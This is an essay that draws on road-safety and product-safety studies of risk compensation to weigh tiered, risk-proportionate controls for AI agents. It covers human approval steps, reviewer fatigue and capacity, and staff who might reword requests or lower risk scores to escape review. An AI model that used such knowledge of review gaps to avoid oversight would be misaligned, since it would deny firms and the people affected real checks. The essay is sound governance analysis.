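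In 1986, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans compared risk homeostasis theory with a wide variety of accident data. He found that road users respond to safety changes in many different ways, and that their responses can cancel the benefit completely but seldom do. In a 1998 rebuttal of the theory, O'Neill and Williams repeated Evans's remark that it has about as much credence as a flat earth. Their criticism was of homeostasis, so it does not rule out the partial offset that Peltzman's theory allows.

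Long-run trends also count against Wilde's theory, which is consistent with a lasting fall in traffic deaths per mile but not per head. US traffic deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

Wilde can answer that Americans came to accept less risk over those decades. But according to Vrolix, the road safety researcher Rune Elvik objects that Wilde's theory does not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measure of the target, a supporter can explain a steady accident rate as homeostasis and a falling one as a lower target, so no accident record could prove the theory wrong.

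The theory may still be testable another way. Hoyes and colleagues argue that it would fail if the costs and benefits of taking risks turned out not to matter. In a 1994 driving simulator experiment, higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster but did not change how often they crashed, while a higher penalty for crashing cut crashes without changing speed. Both results fit Wilde's theory. But a simulated crash injures nobody, and Maheshri and Winston argue that an experiment without physical and financial danger removes the trade-off it should measure.

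Risk homeostasis still has supporters outside the laboratory. Adams (2007), in *Risk compensation deniers*, notes that research for British street design guidance recommends that planners take it into account. Adams also points to the popularity of "shared space" street design, which removes kerbs, markings and signs so that drivers feel less sure of themselves and slow down. Slower driving on such streets would be evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but most sceptics already accept that.

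### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Later studies weakened Peltzman's finding that drivers offset virtually all the gain from the 1960s car safety rules. Leon Robertson reanalysed the data in 1977, found numerous errors, and showed that Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

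Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so researchers can use their deaths to test whether belts make drivers careless. If they do, more people outside cars should die, and several early studies found this. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming the belts for these rises. William Evans and John Graham found that US belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, they also found that deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

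These rises apply to far fewer people than the 8% fall does. About 35,000 car occupants died on US roads each year in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with about 5,000 people outside cars. An 8% fall in occupant deaths means about 2,800 fewer deaths a year, while a 10% rise in deaths outside cars means about 500 more.

The early studies also had a problem with cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up when they expect danger. Belt use and deaths can therefore rise together even if belts leave driving unchanged. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tried to solve this with data on belt use from every US state between 1983 and 1997. States passed their laws at different times, and some let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), while others let police fine only drivers already stopped for something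 else (secondary enforcement). Cohen and Einav used these differences to isolate changes in belt use caused by the law rather than by drivers' sense of danger.

Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. By this method, 10% higher belt use went with about 1.3% fewer deaths inside cars and about 0.4% fewer outside them, though the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A simple comparison had shown about 1.6% more deaths outside cars, which looks like risk compensation.

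That result is consistent with a modest offset. The 95% margin of error around the 0.4% fall extends to a rise of about 2%. With 5,000 deaths a year outside cars and 35,000 inside, a 2% rise would mean roughly 100 extra deaths for every 455 lives saved, so harm to bystanders would offset about a fifth of the benefit. A full offset from such harm is well outside the margin of error.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, primary enforcement went with 8% to 9% more deaths outside cars, which they call a puzzle. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with 22 more years of data, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. They found that primary enforcement cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, with no general increase in deaths among other people. But when they gave more weight to populous states, deaths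 outside cars rose after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement in three of four versions of the model. The evidence clearly favours a small effect on bystanders, but it does not quite settle the question.

A few researchers have observed driving behaviour directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Lund and Zador (1984) measured speed, following distance and two kinds of behaviour at junctions before and after the change, and compared them with Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The only notable difference was that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways. But in a Dutch experiment, "hard-core" non-users who buckled up at the experimenter's request drove faster, followed more closely and braked later, according to *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN.

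The two findings can both be right if committed non-users respond more than most people. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) notes that even if risk compensation theory is correct, not everyone subject to a safety measure will compensate. An average response near zero may therefore include a strong response from a few people. For AI agents, a few strong responses could matter a great deal if they come from the firms with the most agents.

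### How much safety went missing

The newest challenge to the view that offsets are small comes from Maheshri and Winston. They observe that crash tests and studies of police accident reports credit seat belts with a 40% to 60% cut in deaths, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore how people drive before a crash happens. The chance of dying on the road has two parts:

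chance of death = chance of a crash × chance of death in a crash

A crash test measures only how likely a crash is to be fatal. Suppose seat belts cut that likelihood by 45%. If people who wear belts respond by crashing 20% more often, their overall chance of death falls to 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66 of its old level, a drop of 34% instead of 45%. The offset share is therefore about 24%. A full offset would require them to crash 82% more often, which is a lot for a feeling of security to cause.

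Comparing 45% with 10% exaggerates the gap, though, because not everyone wears a belt once a law passes. In Cohen and Einav's data, belt use averaged 30% where there was no law, and primary enforcement raised it by about 22 percentage points. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 45% and the new wearers were typical drivers, total occupant deaths should have fallen by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%. By this rough calculation, between a fifth and a little over half of the expected reduction did not occur, compared with the three quarters or more that the raw figures imply.

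Some of that shortfall probably has causes other than riskier driving. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and because they were already less likely to crash, their belts save fewer lives than average. Surveyors also counted belts at chosen sites in daylight, mostly midweek, and some of the drivers they saw wearing belts may not have worn them on a Saturday night.

Maheshri and Winston add that US belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They concede that this comparison holds nothing else constant. For example, it doesn't account for the increase in driving or the arrival of smartphones.

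### Airbags and the people who buy them

When people choose whether to use a safeguard, researchers have to separate who adopts it from how they behave afterwards. Hoy (2023) calls the first recruitment and notes that it could bring in people with either higher or lower accident risk. Comparisons between firms that use strict controls on agents and firms that don't will have the same problem. If careful firms adopt the controls first, these comparisons will overstate the controls' benefit and understate any offset.

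Winston and colleagues tried to deal with this by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were still optional. Of these drivers, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers modeled each driver's choice of equipment and accident record together. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the equipment, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

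The injury data are too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. Airbags reduced the chance of a visible or worse injury by an estimated 20%, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 69% fall and a 29% rise. Only 16 of the 646 accidents in the sample caused an injury of that severity, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

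The expected benefit is also unclear. A footnote in the paper compares the 20% fall with a government prediction of up to 40%, which would give an offset share of 50%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the government's prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths, and the offset is zero if the fall is compared with the 20% prediction.

### Racing, helmets and HIV prevention

Economists have studied racing because conditions change little between events. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, similar cars with compulsory safety equipment race on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used this consistency to test whether safer cars lead to more reckless driving. Their data cover 1972–1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).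 They found more crashes as cars became safer. But drivers' chance of injury still fell, according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, so the extra crashes offset only part of the safety gain.

According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), a later study by Andrew Maness of 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013 found that a 10% improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%. If those figures mean 10% fewer injuries per crash and up to 3.8% more crashes, injuries fall by at least about 6.6%, and the added recklessness offsets at most about 34% of the expected reduction.

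*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews. An offset share based only on drivers' injuries would leave out the harm to spectators and crews.

The offset was much larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. In skydiving, parachutes became far more reliable, but many jumpers moved to small, fast canopies, and the death rate per participant stayed roughly constant. People in both sports, like the drivers in Trammell's stock-car example, have an unusually good use for extra safety.

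The evidence on bicycle helmets is less consistent. In one experiment, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while cyclists who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way. Together with Gamble and Walker's laboratory result, this suggests that a helmet can affect how much risk some people take. A Spanish study of accidents in the 1990s found no strong evidence that helmet wearers compensate, but could not rule it out.

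People other than the wearer may also respond to a helmet. Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking a cyclist and found that they passed 8.5 centimetres closer when the cyclist wore a helmet. Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference was unimportant because drivers still left over a metre. Walker disputes this. Similarly, a supplier who hears that a person approves every payment could check remittances less closely, and the firm that runs the agent would never know.

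In HIV prevention, risk compensation seems to depend on the preventive measure. Across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcision, which lowers the chance of infection, did not make men more likely to skip condoms or have several partners. But there is some evidence that people who take preventive HIV drugs use condoms less. Vrolix lists several predictions by Elvik, one of which is that people adapt more to a measure with a larger direct effect. These findings fit that prediction, since the drugs protect much more strongly than circumcision.

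### The estimates side by side

Few of these studies report both the expected and the actual fall in harm, so several of the offset shares below depend on the rough calculations above.

| Safeguard | Expected and actual result | Offset share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules of the 1960s (Peltzman) | Fewer deaths expected, no fall found | About 100% | Re-analyses found errors and a much smaller offset |
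| Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis | Fewer accidents expected, slightly more found | 100% or more | The brakes may do less on the road than in tests |
| Airbags (Winston and colleagues) | 20% or 40% fewer injuries expected, 20% found | 0% or 50% | Only 16 serious accidents; the margin of error runs from below 0% to above 100% |
| Belt laws with primary enforcement (Anderson and colleagues) | About 11% fewer occupant deaths expected, 5% to 9% found | About 20% to 55% | Counts every cause of the shortfall as behaviour |
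| Seat belts, harm to people outside cars only (Cohen and Einav) | No change expected, no significant change found | About 0%, at most about 20% | Leaves out extra risk to the drivers themselves |
| NASCAR safety equipment (Maness) | 10% fewer injuries expected, about 6.6% found | Up to about 34% | Assumes that "recklessness" means crashes |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | Fewer driver casualties expected, no change found | About 100% | Racing drivers gain unusually much from speed |

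The better-designed studies of ordinary motorists point to a partial offset. Apart from Peltzman's disputed estimate, the offsets near 100% come from studies of people who drive for a living. A taxi driver earns more by reaching the next fare sooner. A firm that deploys agents also profits from pushing them harder, so it may resemble the taxi driver more than the ordinary motorist. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and the Munich taxi result was not statistically significant.

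### When people compensate, and whether firms would

In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention workers, James Hedlund surveyed the evidence and proposed four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix sets out in detail. People must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. The payments agent from earlier shows how each condition might apply to a firm.

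Who notices a control depends on where it operates. A clerk who approves payments sees every approval prompt, while the finance director may see only a monthly report that a person approved all the payments. Neither knows about a filter that the model's developer runs on its own servers, unless the developer advertises it. Firms therefore seem most likely to compensate for the controls they install or pay for themselves.

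Hedlund's second condition covers both the task and the person's sense of danger. Better brakes, for instance, make driving easier and also make some road users feel safer. An approval step slows the clerk down and reassures the director, so it affects both. A log that nobody opens probably affects neither the clerk nor the director.

The director has a motive to offset the controls if fear of fraud has limited use of the agent, as in Trammell's model. The clerk gains nothing from larger invoices but saves time by approving them quickly. The contract summariser's users have hardly any motive, because they were already using it almost as much as they wanted.

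Firms vary most in how much freedom their people have to change their behavior. Drivers have a lot of freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A clerk usually cannot raise the agent's payment limit but can always read less carefully. The director can raise the limit unless an outside body has fixed it, and even then the firm can send more payments that fall below the limit.

On this reading, the director meets all four conditions, and the summariser's users may meet only the first. The conditions indicate when to expect some compensation, but not how much.

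Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that people would compensate more for measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for measures that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Vrolix cites later studies that agree. Lund and O'Neill attributed the difference to feedback, since a driver feels the brakes on every trip but may never experience the airbag. Firms therefore won't necessarily compensate more for approval steps, which prevent bad payments, than for a rollback system, which limits the damage afterwards. A firm that reverses a mistaken payment within a minute gets very clear feedback that rollback works, and could relax because of it.

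### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

A reckless driver risks being hurt, but much of the harm from a firm's agent can fall on someone else, such as a supplier. This changes which controls the firm has reason to offset. A control that protects only the supplier leaves the director's own risk unchanged, so it gives the director no new reason to push the agent harder. If a control protects only the firm, as a refund guarantee from the bank might, the director can safely give the agent more work while suppliers face more leaks. Spectators and pit crews at NASCAR races were in the same position as those suppliers.

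Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied US states from 1970 to 1998 and found evidence that insurance increased traffic deaths by giving drivers less reason to take care. This is moral hazard rather than risk compensation, but a firm that passes its losses to others also has less reason to be careful.

A driver also both feels the seat belt and controls the car, whereas in a firm the security team may choose the control while the finance director decides how much work the agent gets and a clerk does the checking. This division could reduce compensation, because a director who never hears about a control cannot respond to it, and budgets and approvals slow any response. It could also increase compensation, because the director may give the agent more work in reliance on the human check without knowing that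 the clerk spends four seconds on each payment. Studies of individual drivers cannot show which effect is stronger.

The biggest difference between drivers and firms that deploy agents is probably scale. Seat belts cut the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, so belted drivers would have to crash 82% more often to cancel the benefit, and few would want to. If a control reduces an agent's incidents by the same proportion, the firm can bring them back to their old level by giving the agent 82% more payments to handle, which it could perhaps do in an afternoon.

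The road studies are least informative about whether seat belts lead people to drive more. Cohen and Einav, and Anderson and colleagues, both measure deaths per mile driven, so deaths from any extra miles would not appear as an offset. Their finding that compensation is small is mainly about how carefully people drive each mile. For agents, the nearest equivalent to deaths per mile is errors per payment, not a firm's total losses.

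## The case for matching controls to the risk of each agent

Studies of seat belts and airbags compare a safeguard with no safeguard. Defenders of proportionate controls instead compare tiers with a single set of rules for every agent, and they expect deployers to respond worse to the single set.

### What can go wrong under one set of rules

Suppose the firm with the contract summariser and the payments agent puts both under the same controls. If the controls are strict enough for payments, someone has to approve every summary, and employees may start pasting contracts into a chatbot the firm has never checked. If the controls are light enough for summaries, the payments agent can move money with little more than a usage log in place.

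Gartner warns in its 2026 notice that over-restricting simple agents slows work and drives "shadow development", in which staff build tools without approval, while under-restricting autonomous agents raises security and compliance risks. Gartner also forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

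These judgements come from a company that sells advice, and the notice gives no data or method to support them. Even if the forecast comes true, it will be weak evidence for tiers. Firms can have governance gaps for many reasons besides uniform rules, and a firm that demotes an agent after an incident is doing roughly what a tier scheme should make it do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue for proportionate controls because the same model can be almost harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on its tools and surroundings. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. Applying the same standards to both would either burden the first needlessly or leave the second with weak safeguards, which they call "twin pitfalls". This is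 a good reason to expect uniform rules to fit badly, but they do not measure how people behave under such rules.

There is a little evidence about what users want. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Even so, 13 of the 21 respondents worried about subtle bugs that pass review. But a preference for fewer interruptions does not show that people will bypass a system that interrupts them constantly. Comparing existing products could provide a better test. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding tool Gemini CLI has a restricted mode that asks about every action, while Cursor can ask only when it estimates that the risk is high.

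### Permission as a separate decision

A firm may also give an agent more freedom just because the agent has become more capable. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prevent this in *Separating Capability from Permission*, based on their work at the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

Each agent gets two ratings from 1 to 5, one for what it can do and one for what the firm permits it to do. The capability rating sets the highest permission level the firm can consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the firm considers a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, where the agent performs only single tasks on request, the firm should redesign the application before deploying it.

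ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole process alone (level 4), but a person approves consequential steps (level 3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but may only give advice (level 2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

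With this separation, a better model does not automatically receive more authority. The permission works like the cap in Trammell's model, except that the firm sets the cap itself and can raise it. Zheng and colleagues expect firms to raise it as "operational confidence grows". That is reasonable if the confidence comes from evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. But a year without incidents at level 3 may only mean that supervisors caught the mistakes, in which case moving the agent to level 4 removes the safeguard that prevented the incidents.

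### The argument from scarce attention

The most practical argument for tiers is that people have limited time to check what agents do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that approving every action becomes impossible. It recommends matching human oversight to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

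Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes to check 200 requests from agents. Ten are dangerous, and each would cost the firm $10,000 if it went through. If the reviewer treats the requests equally, each gets 18 seconds. If a tier scheme correctly identifies the ten dangerous ones, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and use the remaining ten minutes to spot-check 33 of the other 190 requests at 18 seconds each.

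The result depends on how many dangerous requests each kind of check catches. If, for illustration, an 18-second look catches 40% and a five-minute review catches 90%, equal treatment misses six dangerous requests, which cost $60,000. Tiering misses one, which costs $10,000, and the reviewer still works for only an hour.

Now suppose the scheme puts five of the dangerous requests in the low tier and five harmless ones in the high tier. The reviewer misses an average of 0.5 of the five dangerous requests still in the high tier. Each request in the low tier has a 17% chance of a spot check, and a spot check has a 40% chance of catching the danger, so the reviewer catches only about 7% of the dangerous requests there and misses about 4.65 of the five. The total is about 5.15 missed requests, or $51,500. The advantage over equal treatment shrinks from $50,000 to $8,500.

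If quick looks are more effective than this, the advantage can disappear or reverse:

| Dangerous requests caught by an 18-second look (assumed) | Missed with equal treatment | Missed with correct tiers | Missed with five dangerous requests in the low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Under equal treatment, every dangerous request gets at least a quick review. Under tiering, about five in six low-tier requests get no review, so tiering does badly when it puts dangerous requests in that tier.

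The cause of the misplacement determines whether it counts as offsetting. If staff reworded the five requests to avoid the long review, the offset share is 83%, because at a 40% catch rate the tiers prevented only 0.85 of the five misses the firm expected them to prevent. If an assessor misplaced the requests by mistake, the firm loses just as much money, but the offset share is zero because nobody's behaviour has changed.

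The example also favors tiering in two ways. First, its high tier holds only ten requests. If the tier held 100, including all the dangerous ones, the reviewer's 50 minutes would allow 30 seconds for each, not much better than 18. Second, the example sorts individual requests, as Dayos does, while many schemes sort whole agents. If all 200 requests came from the payments agent, those schemes would put them all in the same tier, and the reviewer would again have 18 seconds for each.

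*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can sort requests automatically, blocking forbidden actions, allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. The paper says that accurate sorting is critical and that very fine categories become a burden to maintain.

### Evidence that sorting helps reviewers

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. A program scores each of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which each extra review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the program sent every action to the reviewer. That share fell to 42% when the program sent only 64% of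 the actions.

Sending fewer routine actions for review also made the simulated reviewer harder to exploit. An attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, because the reviewer was already tired when the malicious action arrived. Under a policy that sent 26%, the same attack never succeeded.

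Turan acknowledges that these results come from an assumed pattern of fatigue, not from measurements of people. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with 5% in the example above, so the percentages are a poor guide to a normal workday. The simulation supports the narrower point that reviewing every action can be less safe than reviewing a selection.

Some real data comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors ignore many of the warnings. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same checking service. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the centre that displayed them differently according to severity, and 10% at the centre that did not.

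The difference was largest for the most severe alerts, with 100% compliance at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. But the presentation slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* shows that the tiered hospital's software used a hard stop for these alerts, so the 100% reflects a block rather than closer attention. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and compliance with those was also higher at the tiered hospital, at 29% against 10%. The slide suggests that doctors there were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in many other ways, and the study measured compliance, not harm to patients.

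Labeling a risk severe does not guarantee that people will pay attention to it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Many were false alarms, and one combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so the doctors were usually right. But doctors who are right to dismiss most top-tier alerts have little reason to read the next one closely. A firm that puts too many agents in its top tier could likewise stop paying close attention to them.

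### Whether firms can assign the right tier

Tiering works as its defenders intend only if firms assign tiers correctly, update them as agents change, and do not alter their behaviour to get a lighter tier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge the first condition when they note that risk-proportionate regulation assumes people can adequately categorise AI systems by risk.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, give a detailed method for assigning agents to risk tiers. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what actions it may take, how sensitive its data is, and whether anyone can reverse its mistakes. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the top tier, and a single 2 is enough for the middle tier. Top-tier controls can include validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring and board approval.

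Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low scores should cancel out a high one, so the rule keeps a low average from hiding a serious danger. In one of the worked examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

Their own examples show how hard the scoring is. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and the scoring guide gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet their example transaction agent gets a 1 for the actions it may take, the same score as an agent that only reads or advises. It also gets a 1 for reversibility, although IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions. These scores put the agent in the middle tier, but a 3 for its authority alone would have put it in the top one. With these scores, it could be placed in a lower tier than the contract summariser if the contracts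 contained regulated data.

The strict rule also limits how much reviewer attention a firm can save. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. A firm with a similar mix would have few agents that it could spend less time reviewing.

Liu and colleagues admit that scoring is subjective, but they report no test of whether different assessors reach the same tier. Zheng and colleagues likewise leave the consistency of their ratings to future work. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a related test, in which two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one point in 96.7%. Such small disagreements have little effect on an average, but under ARC's rule, a one-point difference on one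 dimension can move an agent into another tier.

Turan found a wider spread when three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, judged the 125 coding actions. The cautious persona called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. People might agree more or less than the personas did, but two sensible managers could easily disagree about where the low tier should end.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. OSHA had allocated some inspections at random, and each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

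OSHA targeted workplaces by risk, using their past injury rates. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) explains that this approach sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone seriously. Similarly, a new agent could look safe because it has no incidents on record yet. These findings support concentrating effort where it does the most good, but they also show that a crude measure of risk can lose much of the benefit.

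### Whether the tier stays right

An agent's risk can change after the firm assigns its tier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or a wider rollout can change an agent so much that it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. They recommend reassessing agents regularly. Liu and colleagues call their assessment a static snapshot and advise users to repeat it after significant changes. Neither paper has data on how often firms reassess their agents.

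For *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) worked with environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland and identified two ways a low rating can mislead. First, an activity may be low-risk only because of the controls on it. For example, a payments agent might qualify for a low tier because it has a strict transfer limit, but the rating is no longer justified if the firm stops checking that the limit works. Second, small risks can add up. Thousands of farms that each discharge a little effluent into a river can together do a lot of damage. Similarly, a firm could have hundreds of low-tier agents, each with access to a few client records.

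Closer monitoring would catch more of these problems, but it would use up the time that tiering is supposed to save. Black and Baldwin expect classification within the low tier to be "broad brush" for this reason. The reviewer example suggests that mistakes in this tier also do the most harm.

Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, is designed to update its controls automatically. It adjusts after each approval or refusal, so if a developer approves several changes to one file, it requests approval for changes to that file less often. In a small test with simulated decisions, Hedwig requested approval for all four changes that a cautious developer would want to review, while the coding agent Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, did so for two. But a developer who approves changes without reading them could cause Hedwig to request approval less often. Hedwig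 records how carefully developers review changes, but the test did not examine whether this prevents the problem.

### Whether deployers respond to the boundary

In the reviewer example, with a 40% catch rate, each dangerous request that moves from the high tier to the low tier adds about $8,300 to the expected loss. If six of the ten dangerous requests move, tiering loses almost all of its advantage. Staff have a reason to move requests down, because a request in the high tier waits for a five-minute review and most requests in the low tier get no review.

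ARC creates a similar incentive. Its intended users include developers, who may want their agents approved quickly, and lowering a single score from 3 to 2 can spare an agent from outside validation. Liu and colleagues consider whether the strict rule will discourage innovation and argue that early warnings will lead developers to build better safeguards. They offer no evidence that developers will do this instead of adjusting their scores.

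Black and Baldwin write that divisions within a regulator can exaggerate their risks to attract more resources, and that an agency may label only as many risks "high" as it can manage. A firm with one overworked reviewer could be tempted to keep its top tier small for the same reason.

Gartner's argument against uniform rules also raises a problem for tiered ones. If strict controls on simple agents drive staff to unapproved tools, strict controls on powerful agents could too. Defenders of tiers can reply that fewer people would bypass strict controls, because tiers impose them on fewer agents and staff are more likely to accept controls when they can see the danger. But those who did bypass them would be using the most dangerous agents, so tiering could reduce the number of workarounds without reducing the harm they cause.

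## Whether light controls on low-tier agents lead to wider use and less care

Even if a firm assigns every agent to a tier honestly, its low tier can end up less safe than planned. Employees may take less care with an agent because it is labeled "low risk", the agent may gain permissions after the firm has classified it, and its suppliers may leave more of the safety work to the firm.

### A "low risk" label and child-resistant caps

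The best-known evidence for a lulling effect comes from medicine bottles. US rules required child-resistant caps on aspirin from 1972 and on prescription drugs from 1974. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with the caps, while poisonings from related products without them rose. *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety* (Hood, 1990) uses this result to argue against product safety regulation in general. It reports two explanations from Viscusi, that parents who thought the caps were "child-proof" took less trouble to keep medicine out of reach, and that some people left bottles open because the caps were hard to get off.

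People leave bottles open to avoid the nuisance of the cap. A usage log on the contract summariser bothers nobody, so only the parents' relaxed storage is a guide to what effect a label might have. Difficult caps may also explain a good part of Viscusi's result. Jo, Ambs and colleagues, in *Child-resistant and tamper-resistant packaging*, describe an experiment in which every older adult could open the ordinary containers, but each child-resistant design was too hard for at least one of them.

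The rise in poisonings from products without caps is the more worrying result for a firm. Parents who became less careful about medicine in general exposed their children to bottles that had no protection. Similarly, employees who get used to trusting the summariser might also trust a chatbot that nobody has assessed. The resulting incidents would happen outside the low tier, so its record would still look good.

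Viscusi acknowledged that other changes in behaviour during the 1970s could have contributed. Other studies are much more favourable to the caps. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared poisonings before the rule with those two to three years after it, and estimated that caps cut them by 45% to 55% for baby aspirin and 40% to 45% for other aspirin. This before-and-after comparison may overstate the caps' effect, because child poisonings had been falling since the 1950s.

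Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, allowed for that long-term trend and for changes in how many drugs people took. He estimated that the caps reduced child deaths from prescription drugs by about 45%, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. Even a perfect cap could have prevented only 100% of the deaths, so the offset share, the part of the expected fall cancelled by changes in parents' behaviour, is at most 55%. At the pessimistic end of the margin of error, the limit is about 73%. The true share is probably well below either figure, because no cap is perfect.

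A later study by Rodgers, which Jo and colleagues include in their review, found that child-resistant caps reduced child deaths from aspirin too. Results for mouthwash, which came under the rules in 1995, are less clear. One study counted more cases of children swallowing it after the rule than before, but did not establish whether the caps had failed or people were buying more mouthwash. A firm that counts incidents in its low tier but not the agents in it will likewise be unable to tell whether its controls are failing or it is running more agents.

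Rodgers's figures cover only products with caps, so they don't rule out the spillover to other products, but any spillover seems to have been small compared with the long-run fall in deaths. According to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*, deaths of young children from the roughly 30 kinds of product that now need child-resistant packaging fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018. Many other things changed over those decades, including medical care.

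The caps therefore seem to have saved many lives even if they made some parents careless. The controls that come with a "low risk" label prevent little harm, so carelessness could more easily outweigh their benefit. If a cap prevents half of all poisonings, a little carelessness still leaves a large gain, but the same carelessness among deployers could outweigh the whole benefit of a usage log.

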